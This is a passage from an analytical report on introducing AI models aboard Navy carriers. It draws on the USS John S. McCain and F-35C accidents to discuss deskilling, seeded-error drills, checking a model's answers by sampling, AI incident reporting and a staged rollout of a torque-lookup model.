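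On a carrier, most of the people at risk of lacking manual skill would be newcomers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose an ability they had, from never-skilling, in which they don't develop it because AI does the work that would have taught them. It also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn wrong methods from a model's errors. If a carrier replaces its crew steadily over forty months, about 2.5 percent leave each month, so eighteen months after a model comes aboard, about 45 percent of the crew will never have worked on that ship without it. Chiefs and officers from other ships can teach them the manual method only if those ships still use it.

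According to Babick, satellite navigation weakened sailors' ability to navigate by the stars within a generation, and the Navy is still trying to recover it. Babick recommends that a ship's second-in-command ask three questions before accepting any AI tool: what manual process exists if the tool fails, whether the crew has trained to work without it, and whether the crew's knowledge has moved into it.

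Rochlin extended his 1989 warning into a book about what computers do to large organizations, *Trapped in the Net* (1997). *Dancing to the Beat of Computer Designers*, in the National Catholic Register, summarizes his argument that people become experts by trial and error, which computers do not allow. He describes airline pilots with that experience who coped with sudden emergencies, and others who could not. Publishers Weekly's piece on the book mentions his concern that nuclear plant operators were becoming less likely to sense when something was going wrong on the plant floor.

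Rochlin also explains the Navy expression "having the bubble", which means that an operator in a ship's combat centre holds the whole situation in mind. Operators who lose the bubble have to say so at once so that others can take over. A sailor who only reads a model's summaries may never have had the bubble, and so would have no loss to report when the summaries stop. Rochlin's examples illustrate this danger but do not measure it. He also wrote before language models, which can make it easier to learn by trial and error than older computers did, for example by generating practice cases.

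### Steering USS *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The Navy had installed a touchscreen system for steering and speed on the ship a year earlier. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain saw at 5:19 that the helmsman was struggling to control steering and speed at once. He ordered the crew to move speed control to the neighbouring station, the lee helm, but they unknowingly moved steering there too.

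The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The rudder had swung to the centre, and the ship began to drift left. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller, because the controls for the two propellers were no longer linked. The right propeller kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship left towards the tanker. The crew regained control about three minutes after the first report, too late to avoid the collision.

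The official reports agree that poor training was among the causes. The Navy found that the sailors operating the controls had "insufficient proficiency and knowledge of the systems". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to the insufficient training and inadequate procedures. PassageMaker reproduces the board's finding that training had not ensured the crew could perform basic functions such as transferring the steering.

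The ship's training had failed in several ways. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporters at ProPublica, found that the chief responsible for teaching the system had received less than an hour of instruction on it. The manual aboard was three years out of date. Soule adds that the helmsman had enlisted only that February and had qualified seven weeks before the collision. The lee helmsman and the sailor supervising the two of them came from the cruiser USS *Antietam*, which did not have the system.

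In the 1980s, people who moved between carriers brought useful knowledge because the ships were similar. In this case, they brought experience with different controls. Even destroyers with the new system did not all have the same version, so a sailor's knowledge from one might not apply on the next. Ships that run different versions of an AI model would have the same problem, and it would be harder to notice because the screens might look identical.

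The captain distrusted the system, which had given dozens of mostly false steering alarms that month, and he often ran it in backup manual mode. Normally, the sailors at both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering, but backup mode removed that safeguard so that another part of the ship could take control in an emergency. Turning off the automation put the crew into a less familiar mode with a danger that neither the captain nor the manual had made clear. A crew that practises switching a model off should also check what else changes, such as a screen that goes blank or a warning that depends on the model.

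Miller and colleagues disagree with the Navy about how much the design mattered. A Navy spokesman blamed human error made worse by complacency and said there was no single cause. The NTSB found that the touchscreen made the sailors' errors more likely. According to Task & Purpose, the board explained in its report that physical throttles give the operator "immediate and tactile feedback" and make it easier to tell whether the propellers are turning at the same speed.

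The Navy then asked its sailors what they wanted. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), the admiral in charge of shipbuilding programmes said the most common request was probably for throttles they could use. The Navy planned to install the first physical throttles in summer 2020, and ProPublica reported plans to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* uses the accident's confusion over who had control to teach other bridge crews. The lesson is useful to crews still waiting for a refit because the same confusion could recur on any ship with the same touchscreen controls.

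### The F-35C crash on *Carl Vinson*

On 24 January 2022 an F-35C fighter struck the back of the flight deck of USS *Carl Vinson* in the South China Sea, slid along the deck and fell into the water. The pilot ejected safely, and the crash injured seven sailors, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *F-35C Lightning II has landing mishap on USS Carl Vinson* (2022).

The pilot was attempting a fast approach he had never tried before. The Aviationist's *F-35C Mishap On USS Carl Vinson Caused By Pilot Error* (2023) reports that he had not switched on two landing aids that adjust the throttle and hold the aircraft's angle to the airflow, so the jet came in with too little power. FlightGlobal quotes the investigator's finding that the pilot was in manual mode but thought he was in an automated one. Defense News' *Pilot error caused F-35 carrier crash and plunge into South China Sea* (2023) reports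 that the jet crashed less than a minute after he began the manoeuvre.

It is unclear whether the crash reflected a loss of manual skill. Naval Air Forces' *Investigation into 2022 F-35C crash aboard Carl Vinson complete* (2023) attributes it to pilot error but adds that the pilot had not been reckless and was current on all his qualifications. He might have landed by hand if he had known he had to. He was preoccupied with the unfamiliar approach and did not complete the checklist that would have shown him the mistake.

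On *John S. McCain* and on this jet, people were wrong about who or what was in control, and more manual practice might not have corrected that. After the crash, the commander who reviewed the investigation directed his staff to work with the manufacturers on a cockpit warning for this situation. A crew working with a model needs something similar. Whoever is doing the job should say aloud when the model goes on or off, for instance "model off, I have the landing order", and someone else should repeat it.

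### Practising with wrong answers and without the model

Sailors who see a wrong answer once a month will find it hard to stay alert for one. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers looking for a tool among other objects missed it 7 percent of the time when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent of the time when only one in a hundred did. Airport security services deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine, and revealing them afterwards.

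A ship could seed errors in the same way, by having a small team plant wrong answers among the model's real ones. The team should base them on errors from the trials ashore and the most recent errors on the ship. For each planted error, a named person must know the right answer and withdraw the wrong one before anyone acts on it. That takes time, so the team should plant errors in maintenance advice or the next day's plan, and use a simulator for landings. Planted errors may differ from those the model makes later, so a crew's good score is better evidence of alertness than of safety.

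Sailors also need to practice doing the job with the model off. Planned practice maintains the skill, while unannounced shutdowns test whether people notice the loss and take over correctly. For a look-up tool, it may be enough for mechanics to find a few procedures in the manual themselves each week. Officers who use a planning tool need more practice, because they have to argue out the plan for a whole day's flying to maintain their planning skill.

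Some limits on the model's use would protect the crew's learning. Newcomers should qualify by hand before they use the model, so that they have a manual skill to preserve. A crew member's qualification to use the model could lapse after a month without doing the job unaided. The ship should also refuse model updates in the last weeks before deployment, when the crew has no time to learn the new version's errors.

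### A sample schedule and its cost

The following schedule is for one advisory tool, such as a model that suggests the landing order. It assumes two watch teams and 12 hours of flying on each flying day, with 40 flying days in the workup and 130 in a six-month deployment. These figures are illustrative, not the Navy's.

| Training | When | Flying hours with the model off | Other team time |
|---|---|---|---|
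| Learning the job by hand | First 10 flying days of the workup | 120 | None |
| Lessons on the model's known errors | Before first use, 4 hours per team | None | 8 hours |
| Planned periods without the model | On deployment, 2 hours a week per team | 104 | None |
| Unannounced shutdowns | On deployment, 1 hour a month per team | 12 | None |
| Seeded errors | On deployment, 2 a week per team, with 5 minutes' review each | None | About 9 hours |
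| Lessons after an update | Two updates, 2 hours per team each time | None | 8 hours |
| Total | | 236 | About 25 hours |

At sea, the ship keeps flying during the 236 hours but loses some flying by working more slowly. If the deck handles a tenth less traffic without the model, the ship loses the equivalent of about 24 hours of flying, or two flying days. The loss could be smaller, since mission times differed by only 2 to 3 percent in the MIT comparison of a planning program with experts' rules. At 3 percent, the ship would lose about seven hours.

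If the deck handles only half as much traffic without the model, the loss is 118 hours, or about ten flying days. The Navy once cut a similar amount, about two weeks, from a workup, with visible effects on safety. The more the ship depended on the model, the larger this loss would be, so managers would be most tempted to cancel the drills when the crew most needed them.

The 104 seeded errors would measure the crew's attention fairly well. If the two teams caught all of them, that would show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than about 3 in 100 errors of that kind. For a single team that caught all 52 of its errors, the limit would be about 6 in 100.

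Model-off periods take up only about 7 percent of flying hours on deployment, compared with the 47 percent of examinations that the Polish doctors did without AI. That may be too little. The crew can check by testing how well the teams work by hand at the end of the workup, for example by timing how long they take to reorder the landings after a breakdown, and repeating the test each month. If the results get worse, the crew should add model-off hours.

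Newcomers' training is harder to fit into this schedule. At the 1987 rate of turnover, about 15 percent of the crew would change during the six months. A newcomer who needs 20 hours of manual practice to qualify would take about ten weeks to get them in the planned periods with the model off. The ship could shorten this by using a simulator, which takes no flying time, or by having newcomers work out each landing order themselves while the rest of the team uses the model.

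## Noticing and reporting small failures

Drills and planted errors keep a crew able to catch a model's mistakes. The crew also has to learn from the real mistakes it catches, and carriers had routines for learning from mistakes long before anyone proposed putting AI aboard.

### Debris walks, graded landings and hazard reports

Before flying starts, sailors line up across the flight deck and walk its length, picking up every loose bolt, washer and scrap of wire, because debris sucked into a jet engine can wreck it. A sailor who finds a bolt also wants to know what it came from. The landing signal officer grades every landing, so a pilot who comes in low gets a bad mark even after catching a cable and doing no damage. Squadrons post the grades where other pilots can see them. Anyone in naval aviation can also file a hazard report about something that could have caused an accident. These reports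 are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and can be submitted anonymously.

All three routines are examples of preoccupation with failure. Dietterich adds that HROs treat even the absence of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They also circulate descriptions of near misses throughout the organization in the hope that somebody can explain them. Rochlin and colleagues saw something similar in the new Association of Air Bos'ns, whose annual meetings let flight-deck specialists from different ships compare experience.

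The unrecorded corrections on the arresting gear were an exception. At 600 to 1,000 settings a day, a first person who erred once in 1,000 settings would produce about one correction every day or two, while one who erred once in 100,000 would produce one every 100 to 170 days. A simple tally kept for a month could have shown which rate was closer to the truth, and therefore how much the ship depended on its listeners.

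The Pentagon is still trying to improve how it records near misses, and asked CNA, a research organization that works largely for the Navy, for advice. Near misses are worth recording because they may have the same precursors as real accidents (Nana, Schleeter and colleagues, 2025).

Learning from a near miss requires noticing it, reporting it, finding its cause and fixing it. In his slides *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich graded AI on similar steps. AI working alone got a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. AI working with people got a C, a D and a D on the same tasks. The grades are for methods older than today's language models, but the later steps are still harder.

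### Wrong answers that look right

A bolt on the deck is visibly out of place, whereas a wrong torque value looks like any other number. Programs can search for anomalies by scoring how surprising each observation is. If a program expects to see an observation *o* with probability P(*o*), the score is

−log P(*o*)

The score is high only for unlikely observations. It would flag a torque of 5,000 where the usual range is 40 to 60, but not a 45 where the manual says 54. A language model is trained to produce likely text, so many of its errors will be plausible ones like the 45.

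A second source of information helps more. Dietterich describes a network of more than 500 automatic weather stations in Africa. Temperature and humidity usually vary together, so an odd combination of the two suggests that one sensor has broken. If the temperature readings look normal by themselves, the fault is probably in the humidity sensor. A ship's crew can likewise compare the model's torque value with the manual and with the value a mechanic recorded at the last refit. If nobody compares the model's answer with anything, an error will go unnoticed until a part fails, and perhaps even after that.

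### How many answers to check

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong, errors occur independently, and a sailor checks 100 randomly chosen answers a day against the manual. The chance of finding at least one error on a given day is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent. The first find takes ten days on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that it takes longer than that.

The table shows what more checking would achieve. In the last row, the sailor checks only the most error-prone kinds of question, on the assumption that a fifth of the questions produce four fifths of the errors. The figure of two minutes per check is also an assumption.

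| Answers checked per day | Chance of a find that day | Average wait for the first find | Wait for a 95% chance of a find | Work per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 10% | 10 days | 30 days | 3.3 hours |
| 300 at random | 26% | 3.3 days | 10 days | 10 hours |
| 1,000 at random | 63% | 1 day | 3 days | 33 hours |
| 100 from the worst fifth | 33% | 2.5 days | 7.5 days | 3.3 hours |

Targeting the worst questions works better than tripling the random sample and requires a third as much checking. But it depends on knowing which questions are worst, and it misses the remaining fifth of the errors. A ship could compromise by checking 80 answers from the worst group and 20 at random. The average wait would be about three days, and the random checks would slowly turn up unexpected kinds of error.

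All these figures assume that the checker recognizes every wrong answer. A checker who recognizes only half of them will wait twice as long. Learning what the errors have in common takes even longer. If there were five equally common kinds of error, a sailor checking 100 random answers a day would need about 100 days on average to see a given kind twice.

Checking a sample also prevents few errors directly. If the crew gets 2,000 answers a day from the model, about two are wrong each day. By the time the checker finds the first wrong answer, the crew may have received about twenty, and the other nineteen are still somewhere in the ship's maintenance records and plans. Finding the first error should therefore start a search through earlier answers to similar questions.

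### Telling a fault from chance

A mechanic can usually show someone a sticking valve, but a sailor who gets a wrong answer from an AI model may ask again and get the right one, because the model's answers vary. The sailor may then be tempted to treat the error as a fluke and not report it.

If the model gets a particular question wrong one time in twenty, ten repeats will all come out right 60 percent of the time, so ten correct answers are weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Three hundred correct answers in a row would be strong evidence that the model gets that question wrong less than about once in 100 tries, and a computer ashore can run that many repeats in minutes. But the tester needs the exact wording of the question and the same documents, settings and version of the model. A useful report form would save all of these when the sailor presses a button, since hardly anyone would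 copy them out during a busy watch.

Faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues write that overconfidence in its design and poor assessment of the risk led people to ignore or discount incidents. After one overdose in Texas, the manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the error. After a second, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator reproduced it by retyping the treatment settings very quickly, which allowed programmers to find the flaw in the code. With a language model, reproducing a failure proves that it is real but does not lead to a faulty line of code.

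Changes in the error rate are also easy to confuse with chance. A sailor who checks 100 answers a day should find about three errors a month if the rate is one in 1,000, and about six if an update doubles it. But even at the original rate, six or more errors would turn up by chance about one month in twelve. The crew could wait several more months for clearer evidence, or the Navy could combine results from several ships that use the same version.

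### Finding the cause and repairing it

When the arresting gear's dial disagrees with its valve, a mechanic can trace the fault to a cam and adjust it. Some of a model's errors have equally ordinary causes. The software may have given the model an outdated manual, a badly scanned table, or a document missing its last page. A technician can find these causes by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the question. If the model gives the wrong torque 20 times in 100 with the scanned table and 0 times in 100 with a typed copy, the scan is a cause, and somebody aboard can replace it.

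Other errors remain even when the documents are correct and the question is clear. Rewording the question may show when such an error appears, for instance only when the question mentions two aircraft types, but it doesn't explain why the network makes the error.

The crew can still work around an error it cannot explain. It can stop using the model for that kind of question, require a second person to look up the value, or add an ordinary program that rejects numbers outside the manual's range. The developer can retrain the model, but this may introduce errors elsewhere.

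A repair is easiest to test when the error was frequent. If the model got a question wrong in one run out of five and the repair did nothing, fourteen correct runs in a row would still happen about 4 percent of the time. The tester also has to try related questions, because retraining may correct the model's answer about one bolt and leave the error in place for the bolt next to it. When errors are rare and scattered over many subjects, confirming a repair takes thousands of checks.

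Kroll and colleagues would object to searching for a single cause, since they trace accidents to combinations of factors. A wrong torque value does harm only if a mechanic trusts it and an inspector misses it. Investigators should therefore also ask why the mechanic did not open the manual. The crew can answer that question and act on it without understanding the model.

### When errors start to look normal

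The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found hot gas damage to the rubber seals in the boosters. The design did not allow for any, but the shuttle kept coming back safely, so people at NASA and its contractor came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule, because the idea of what was normal shifted gradually. Kroll and colleagues stress that the causes were social, political and economic as well as technical.

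An AI model could produce the same effect faster because it can make many more harmless errors than a shuttle can make flights. Suppose a wrong answer causes real damage once in 500 times. A crew that has seen 300 wrong answers has a 55 percent chance of having seen no damage, which would give it reason to think the errors do not matter. If ten such crews pooled their 3,000 errors, they would expect six damaging ones, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 400. Shared records would therefore show a danger that most crews could not see from their own experience.

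The checks can also decay. A sailor who checks 100 answers a day finds nothing on nine days out of ten, so the work soon seems pointless to the sailor and to any supervisor who is short of people. Kroll and colleagues describe a "drift towards failure" in which organizations stop following procedures that seem unnecessary and undervalue maintenance. The decline of the arresting gear on *Truman* fits that description. Kroll and colleagues also warn that people may treat safety tasks as ends in themselves, which would happen here if the sailor ticked 100 boxes without opening the manual.

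A limit set in advance makes the shift harder to overlook. For example, the crew could agree to stop using the model for a job if the checks find three or more wrong answers in a week. With 700 random checks a week and a true error rate of one in 1,000, the errors found would reach that limit by chance in about one week out of thirty. If the rate rose to five in 1,000, they would reach it in about two weeks out of three. Officers could still raise the limit, but they would have to do so openly and give a reason.

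Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff and a culture that tolerates "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. Carriers may already have such people. Rochlin and colleagues describe old chiefs who stayed aboard to argue for tradition and experience against young officers with new ideas.

### Where reports of AI errors go

The Pentagon has announced more schemes for recording AI errors than it is known to run. In November 2023 it published a responsible AI toolkit that included an AI Incident Repository. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) reported that staff could not yet use the repository because developers were still building it. In June 2026 the law firm Wiley wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal programme monitored AI incidents comprehensively.

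Wiley described Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft part of the annual defence bill. The section would set up a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents. Incidents would include any event in which an AI system "causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm", so the programme would cover errors that someone caught in time. The draft also favours reporting without punishment and sharing lessons. Wiley thought it might protect contractors less than they would like.

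*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. Any such programme would still need to survive negotiations between the two chambers.

A separate Senate bill would put the duty to report on companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to report a security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of judging it material. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still accurate. A ship could learn of a known flaw this way, but the company will not know about most of the wrong answers that sailors quietly correct.

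The table compares these proposals with existing schemes, using the case of a carrier mechanic who catches a wrong torque value given by a model.

| Scheme | Who reports | Would it record the mechanic's error? |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Safety Command hazard reports | People in the Navy and Marine Corps | Yes, if the mechanic files a report |
| House proposal | Service members, civilian staff and contractors | Probably, if it becomes law and the mechanic files a report |
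| Senate bill | Large AI contractors | Only if the company hears of it and judges it material |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Mainly civilian pilots, controllers and mechanics | No, but it would take a similar report from an airline |
| OECD's AI incident monitor | Nobody, since it draws on news coverage | Almost certainly not |

The NASA system is probably the best model for the Navy to copy. It has collected well over a million confidential reports since 1976. NASA runs it, but a separate agency regulates pilots and can punish them. That agency generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Sailors may need similar protection, because reporting a chatbot's error can mean admitting that they used it for an unapproved task.

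Registers compiled from news reports record a different kind of event. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy for Military Dominance* (2026), logs the announcement of a Pentagon policy because the policy could lead to harm. Software wrote the entry's summary. Such a register can show which risks attract attention, but its totals are weak evidence of how often AI gives wrong answers at work.

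Published Pentagon counts cover uses of AI rather than errors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports 378 uses as of February. Officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one use each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and four had not identified operational risks. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole Pentagon, but an office that does not monitor outputs will find few errors to report.

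The department also has few people to collect such reports. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. Officials told GAO that they did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganization. GAO says another branch plans to gather and share lessons about responsible AI across the department. Until that sharing works, a carrier crew that wants a record of its model's errors will have to keep its own and send copies to the other ships.

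### What software makes easier

Software also has an advantage over an arresting engine for learning from errors, because a ship can automatically save every question and answer. If a model suggested arresting-gear settings, the Navy could compare them with the settings the crew finally used, exclude unnecessary overrides, and get the count of corrections it never kept in the 1980s. The log would not show errors that everyone accepted, so people would still need to check a sample of the accepted suggestions.

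Several ships can also search for errors together. Rochlin and colleagues noted that no two carriers were quite alike and that the Navy could rarely upgrade them all at once, but copies of an AI model can be identical. If a model gave one wrong answer in 1,000, a ship that checked 100 random answers a day would find its first error in about ten days on average. Ten ships using the same version and checking at the same rate would find one in about a day, and every ship with working radio links could learn of it by the next morning.

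A repair can reach the whole fleet just as quickly, whereas new throttles for the destroyers were to take years. But a bad repair could put the same new error on every ship at once. The Navy could limit this risk by updating one or two ships first, but the fleet would then run two versions for a while, making it harder to combine the ships' results.

Language models could also help by grouping hazard reports that describe the same problem in different words. One sailor may write that a pin "walked out" and another that a retainer "was loose", and a search for either phrase would miss the other report. Grouping errors do little harm when the model lists the reports in each group, because a safety officer can read them and reject a false match in minutes.

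Patterns that the model misses are a bigger concern, since nobody sees them. The risk is greatest when the reports concern the model's own errors, because a model that has a wrong torque value may classify a correct report about it as the sailor's mistake. A different model might have the same error. Before relying on the tool, the safety office could have people sort several hundred old reports by hand, then count how many of the patterns they found the model misses. Someone should also keep reading a few reports chosen at random, including those the model marked as unimportant.

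## Bringing a model aboard in stages

A ship that records its model's errors can use the record to decide how much more work to give the model. Carrier crews build up flight operations in a similar way. Rochlin and colleagues report that after a refit, crews spend many weeks just qualifying the deck to handle individual aircraft, and many more working with gradually increasing numbers of them. The safety limits stay fixed while the crew improves its speed and capability within them.

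### Five stages

A model could come aboard on the same pattern. Testers would start with bench tests ashore, asking it questions with known answers. In shadow running, the model would work alongside the crew at sea, but its output would not affect the work. After that, people would see the model's advice only once they had recorded their own decision. In limited live use, they would see the model's answer before deciding, but only for a few low-risk tasks. In full use, the crew could rely on the model for every task on an approved list.

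| Stage | Evidence to collect | Condition for moving on | Sign of trouble | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests ashore | Wrong answers, and invented answers to questions that have none | Error rate below a limit set in advance | Errors cluster in one kind of question | The model or its documents change |
| Shadow running | Every disagreement with the crew, and who was right | Error rate at sea also below the limit | More errors than the bench tests predicted | Kinds of error that the bench tests missed |
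| Advice after the decision | How people settle disagreements | People reject nearly all wrong advice | Careless first answers | People often switch to wrong answers |
| Limited live use | Random checks, and how often users open the source | Errors stay below the limit as use grows | Users stop opening the source | A wrong answer reaches the equipment |
| Full use | Random checks, near misses and results of manual practice | None | Busy teams skip the checks | Errors exceed the limit |

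Managers will probably be most tempted to skip shadow running, because someone has to grade the model and the crew gets no help from it. But shadow running is the first time the model receives questions as tired mechanics type them, with the manuals the ship actually has. It cannot show how people will react to the advice, so a good result doesn't justify going straight to live use.

The Navy did not introduce the touchscreen controls on *John S. McCain* in stages. Eric Lofgren, a defence acquisition specialist quoted in *Machine Failing*, thinks it should probably have tried them on smaller ships first, with continuous user feedback. He is judging in hindsight, but a small trial could plausibly have exposed the confusion over which station was steering.

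### Torque values from the bench to a deployment

Suppose a carrier's crew wants to use a model to find torque values in maintenance manuals. Mechanics look up 200 values a day by hand and get one in 500 wrong, and the crew wants the model to be wrong less than once in 1,000 lookups. These figures are illustrative.

By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 answers without an error show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But a test that allows no errors often rejects good models. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer because a good model is more likely to pass it.

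| The model's true error rate | 3,000 questions, no errors allowed | 10,000 questions, up to 4 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 30% | 63% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 95% |

The testers would also ask the model 300 questions about bolts that do not exist. If it invents a value in eight or fewer answers, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it does so for fewer than one in 20 such questions.

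Shadow running for 40 days would cover 8,000 look-ups, and the model would pass if it made no more than three errors. Grading takes little time because a chief needs to investigate only the disagreements. If the model errs once in 5,000 look-ups, it will make one or two errors and the mechanics about 16, so the chief will have about 18 disagreements to check against the manual. The chief should also check a few hundred cases in which the model and the mechanic agreed. If their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong value less than once in 2.5 million look-ups, so even one shared error would suggest a common cause, such as a misprinted table.

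For the next 60 days, mechanics would record a value and then see the model's answer if it differed. In 12,000 look-ups, this should expose about 24 of their own mistakes. The model would make only two or three, too few to test whether mechanics resist wrong advice. It is better to plant about 24 wrong values during real work and run a larger test in a classroom, with as many correct alerts as wrong ones. Planting 200 during real work would make about nine alerts in ten wrong, and mechanics would learn to dismiss them all, including the 24 useful ones. If mechanics accept no more than four of 200 wrong values in the classroom, this would show with 95 percent confidence that they accept fewer than one in 20 there.

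Limited live use would begin in one shop, on equipment that cannot endanger an aircraft if it fails. The mechanic would see the model's answer beside the manual page. The ship could allow 25 look-ups a day for the first ten days, 50 for the next ten and 100 for the last ten. If the model gives one wrong answer in 1,000, the worst rate the earlier tests were meant to allow, the crew would get about two wrong answers in these 30 days. If mechanics accept one wrong answer in 20, the chance that any wrong value gets used is about 8 percent. The ship has to measure that acceptance rate again, because mechanics now see the model's answer first.

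Full use would mean about 26,000 look-ups in a deployment with 130 working days.

| How mechanics find the value | Wrong values used in a deployment |
|---|---|
| By hand, with one mistake in 500 | 52 |
| With the model, accepting 1 in 20 of its errors | About 1 |
| With the model, accepting 4 in 5 of its errors | About 21 |

Even in the last row, which assumes that mechanics accept wrong advice about as often as the inexperienced radiologists did, the model does better than looking up values by hand. The table slightly overstates the model's advantage because it leaves out mechanics misreading the screen. A mechanic's slip usually affects one bolt, but the model may give the same wrong value every time someone asks about that bolt. The 21 wrong values could therefore be a single error repeated on 21 aircraft.

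With two weeks for the bench tests, the whole introduction would take nearly five months, and limited live use would end well into the deployment. Rochlin and colleagues suggested a similar overlap, in which the final readiness evaluations could run into the start of the deployment if the Navy had to cut workups.

### When to start again

Some changes make part of the evidence obsolete, and the ship should go back to the earliest stage they affect.

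| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | Stage to return to |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model's error rate, and some of what the crew knows about its errors | Bench tests |
| New ship | How the model copes with the ship's equipment and documents, and how well the crew catches its errors | Shadow running |
| New theatre | Results from unlike conditions | Shadow running, for the affected tasks |
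| Large change of crew | How well people catch the model's errors | Advice after the decision |

Installing a new version is the least disruptive of these changes if the ship can keep using the old one while it tests the new one. Moving the same model to another carrier is harder than it looks, because carriers have different equipment and, as Rochlin and colleagues noted, a strong captain could change how a ship operated.

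Results from peacetime trials may not hold in combat. A congressional audit of the Navy's Aegis system, described in *Machine Failing*, found that crews in sea tests could work out roughly when and where the mock threats would appear, partly because aircraft left the test area beforehand. The auditors finished their interviews before *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, so hindsight did not shape what they heard. A peacetime shadow run could likewise make a model look better than it is, because its inputs follow a familiar pattern.

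Because crews change gradually, the ship needs a threshold for repeating the classroom test. It could retest everyone once a quarter of the trained users have left, which would take about ten months at the 1987 rate of turnover. For their first month, newcomers should record their own answers before seeing the model's, whatever stage the rest of the crew has reached.

A ship may also have to change models for reasons unrelated to their errors. In September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish a fast-tracked move of all classified AI work off Anthropic's models, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The move followed a dispute over limits the company wanted on military use. After such a change, a ship could no longer use its record of the old model's errors as a guide to the new one. It would still have its test questions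 if it owned them and had not stored them on the vendor's platform.

### Thirty days from release to deployment

The Pentagon wants to move much faster than this. In a January memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to arrange with vendors to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release. He made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying models and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

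If a new version arrived every month, a ship that restarted shadow running for each one would never finish. But the Navy could shorten the process for updates. It can run 10,000 test questions in hours, and five ships that pooled their results would complete 8,000 shadow look-ups in eight days. Crews who knew the old version might learn the new one's errors in another ten days. Limited live use could begin after about three weeks, within Hegseth's deadline.

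The measures of success may be a bigger obstacle than the deadline. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions. A model in shadow running has no users, so it would score badly. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI" face a funding review, which could discourage drills with the model switched off.

There are good arguments for speed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to help generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. They think the Pentagon was right to clear away old barriers. But the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors on its most secret networks from one to eight without adding evaluation staff or infrastructure to match. A presidential memo in June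 repeated the one-month target and called for assurance that models are reliable, but named no office to provide it. Kane and Chaudhry expect the rush to defeat its own purpose, because operators will avoid a model whose failures nobody has studied.

Waiting to install a new version does little harm when the software supplies torque values. If the new version halved an error rate of one in 1,000, a month's delay would mean about three extra wrong answers in 6,000, and attentive mechanics would catch nearly all of them. Delay could do much more harm with software that helps defend a ship against missiles. Rochlin and colleagues accepted that in war the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts and the Navy must take some risks.

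Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao approved the service's own data and AI strategy in July 2026. According to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), the strategy aims to evaluate promising projects rapidly for full-scale use and to "push risk determinations to the lowest level." On the flight deck, though, the lowest-ranked sailor had the authority to stop the work, not to accept a risk on everyone's behalf. Moving risk decisions down would help if it let a captain keep a model in shadow running despite pressure from above.

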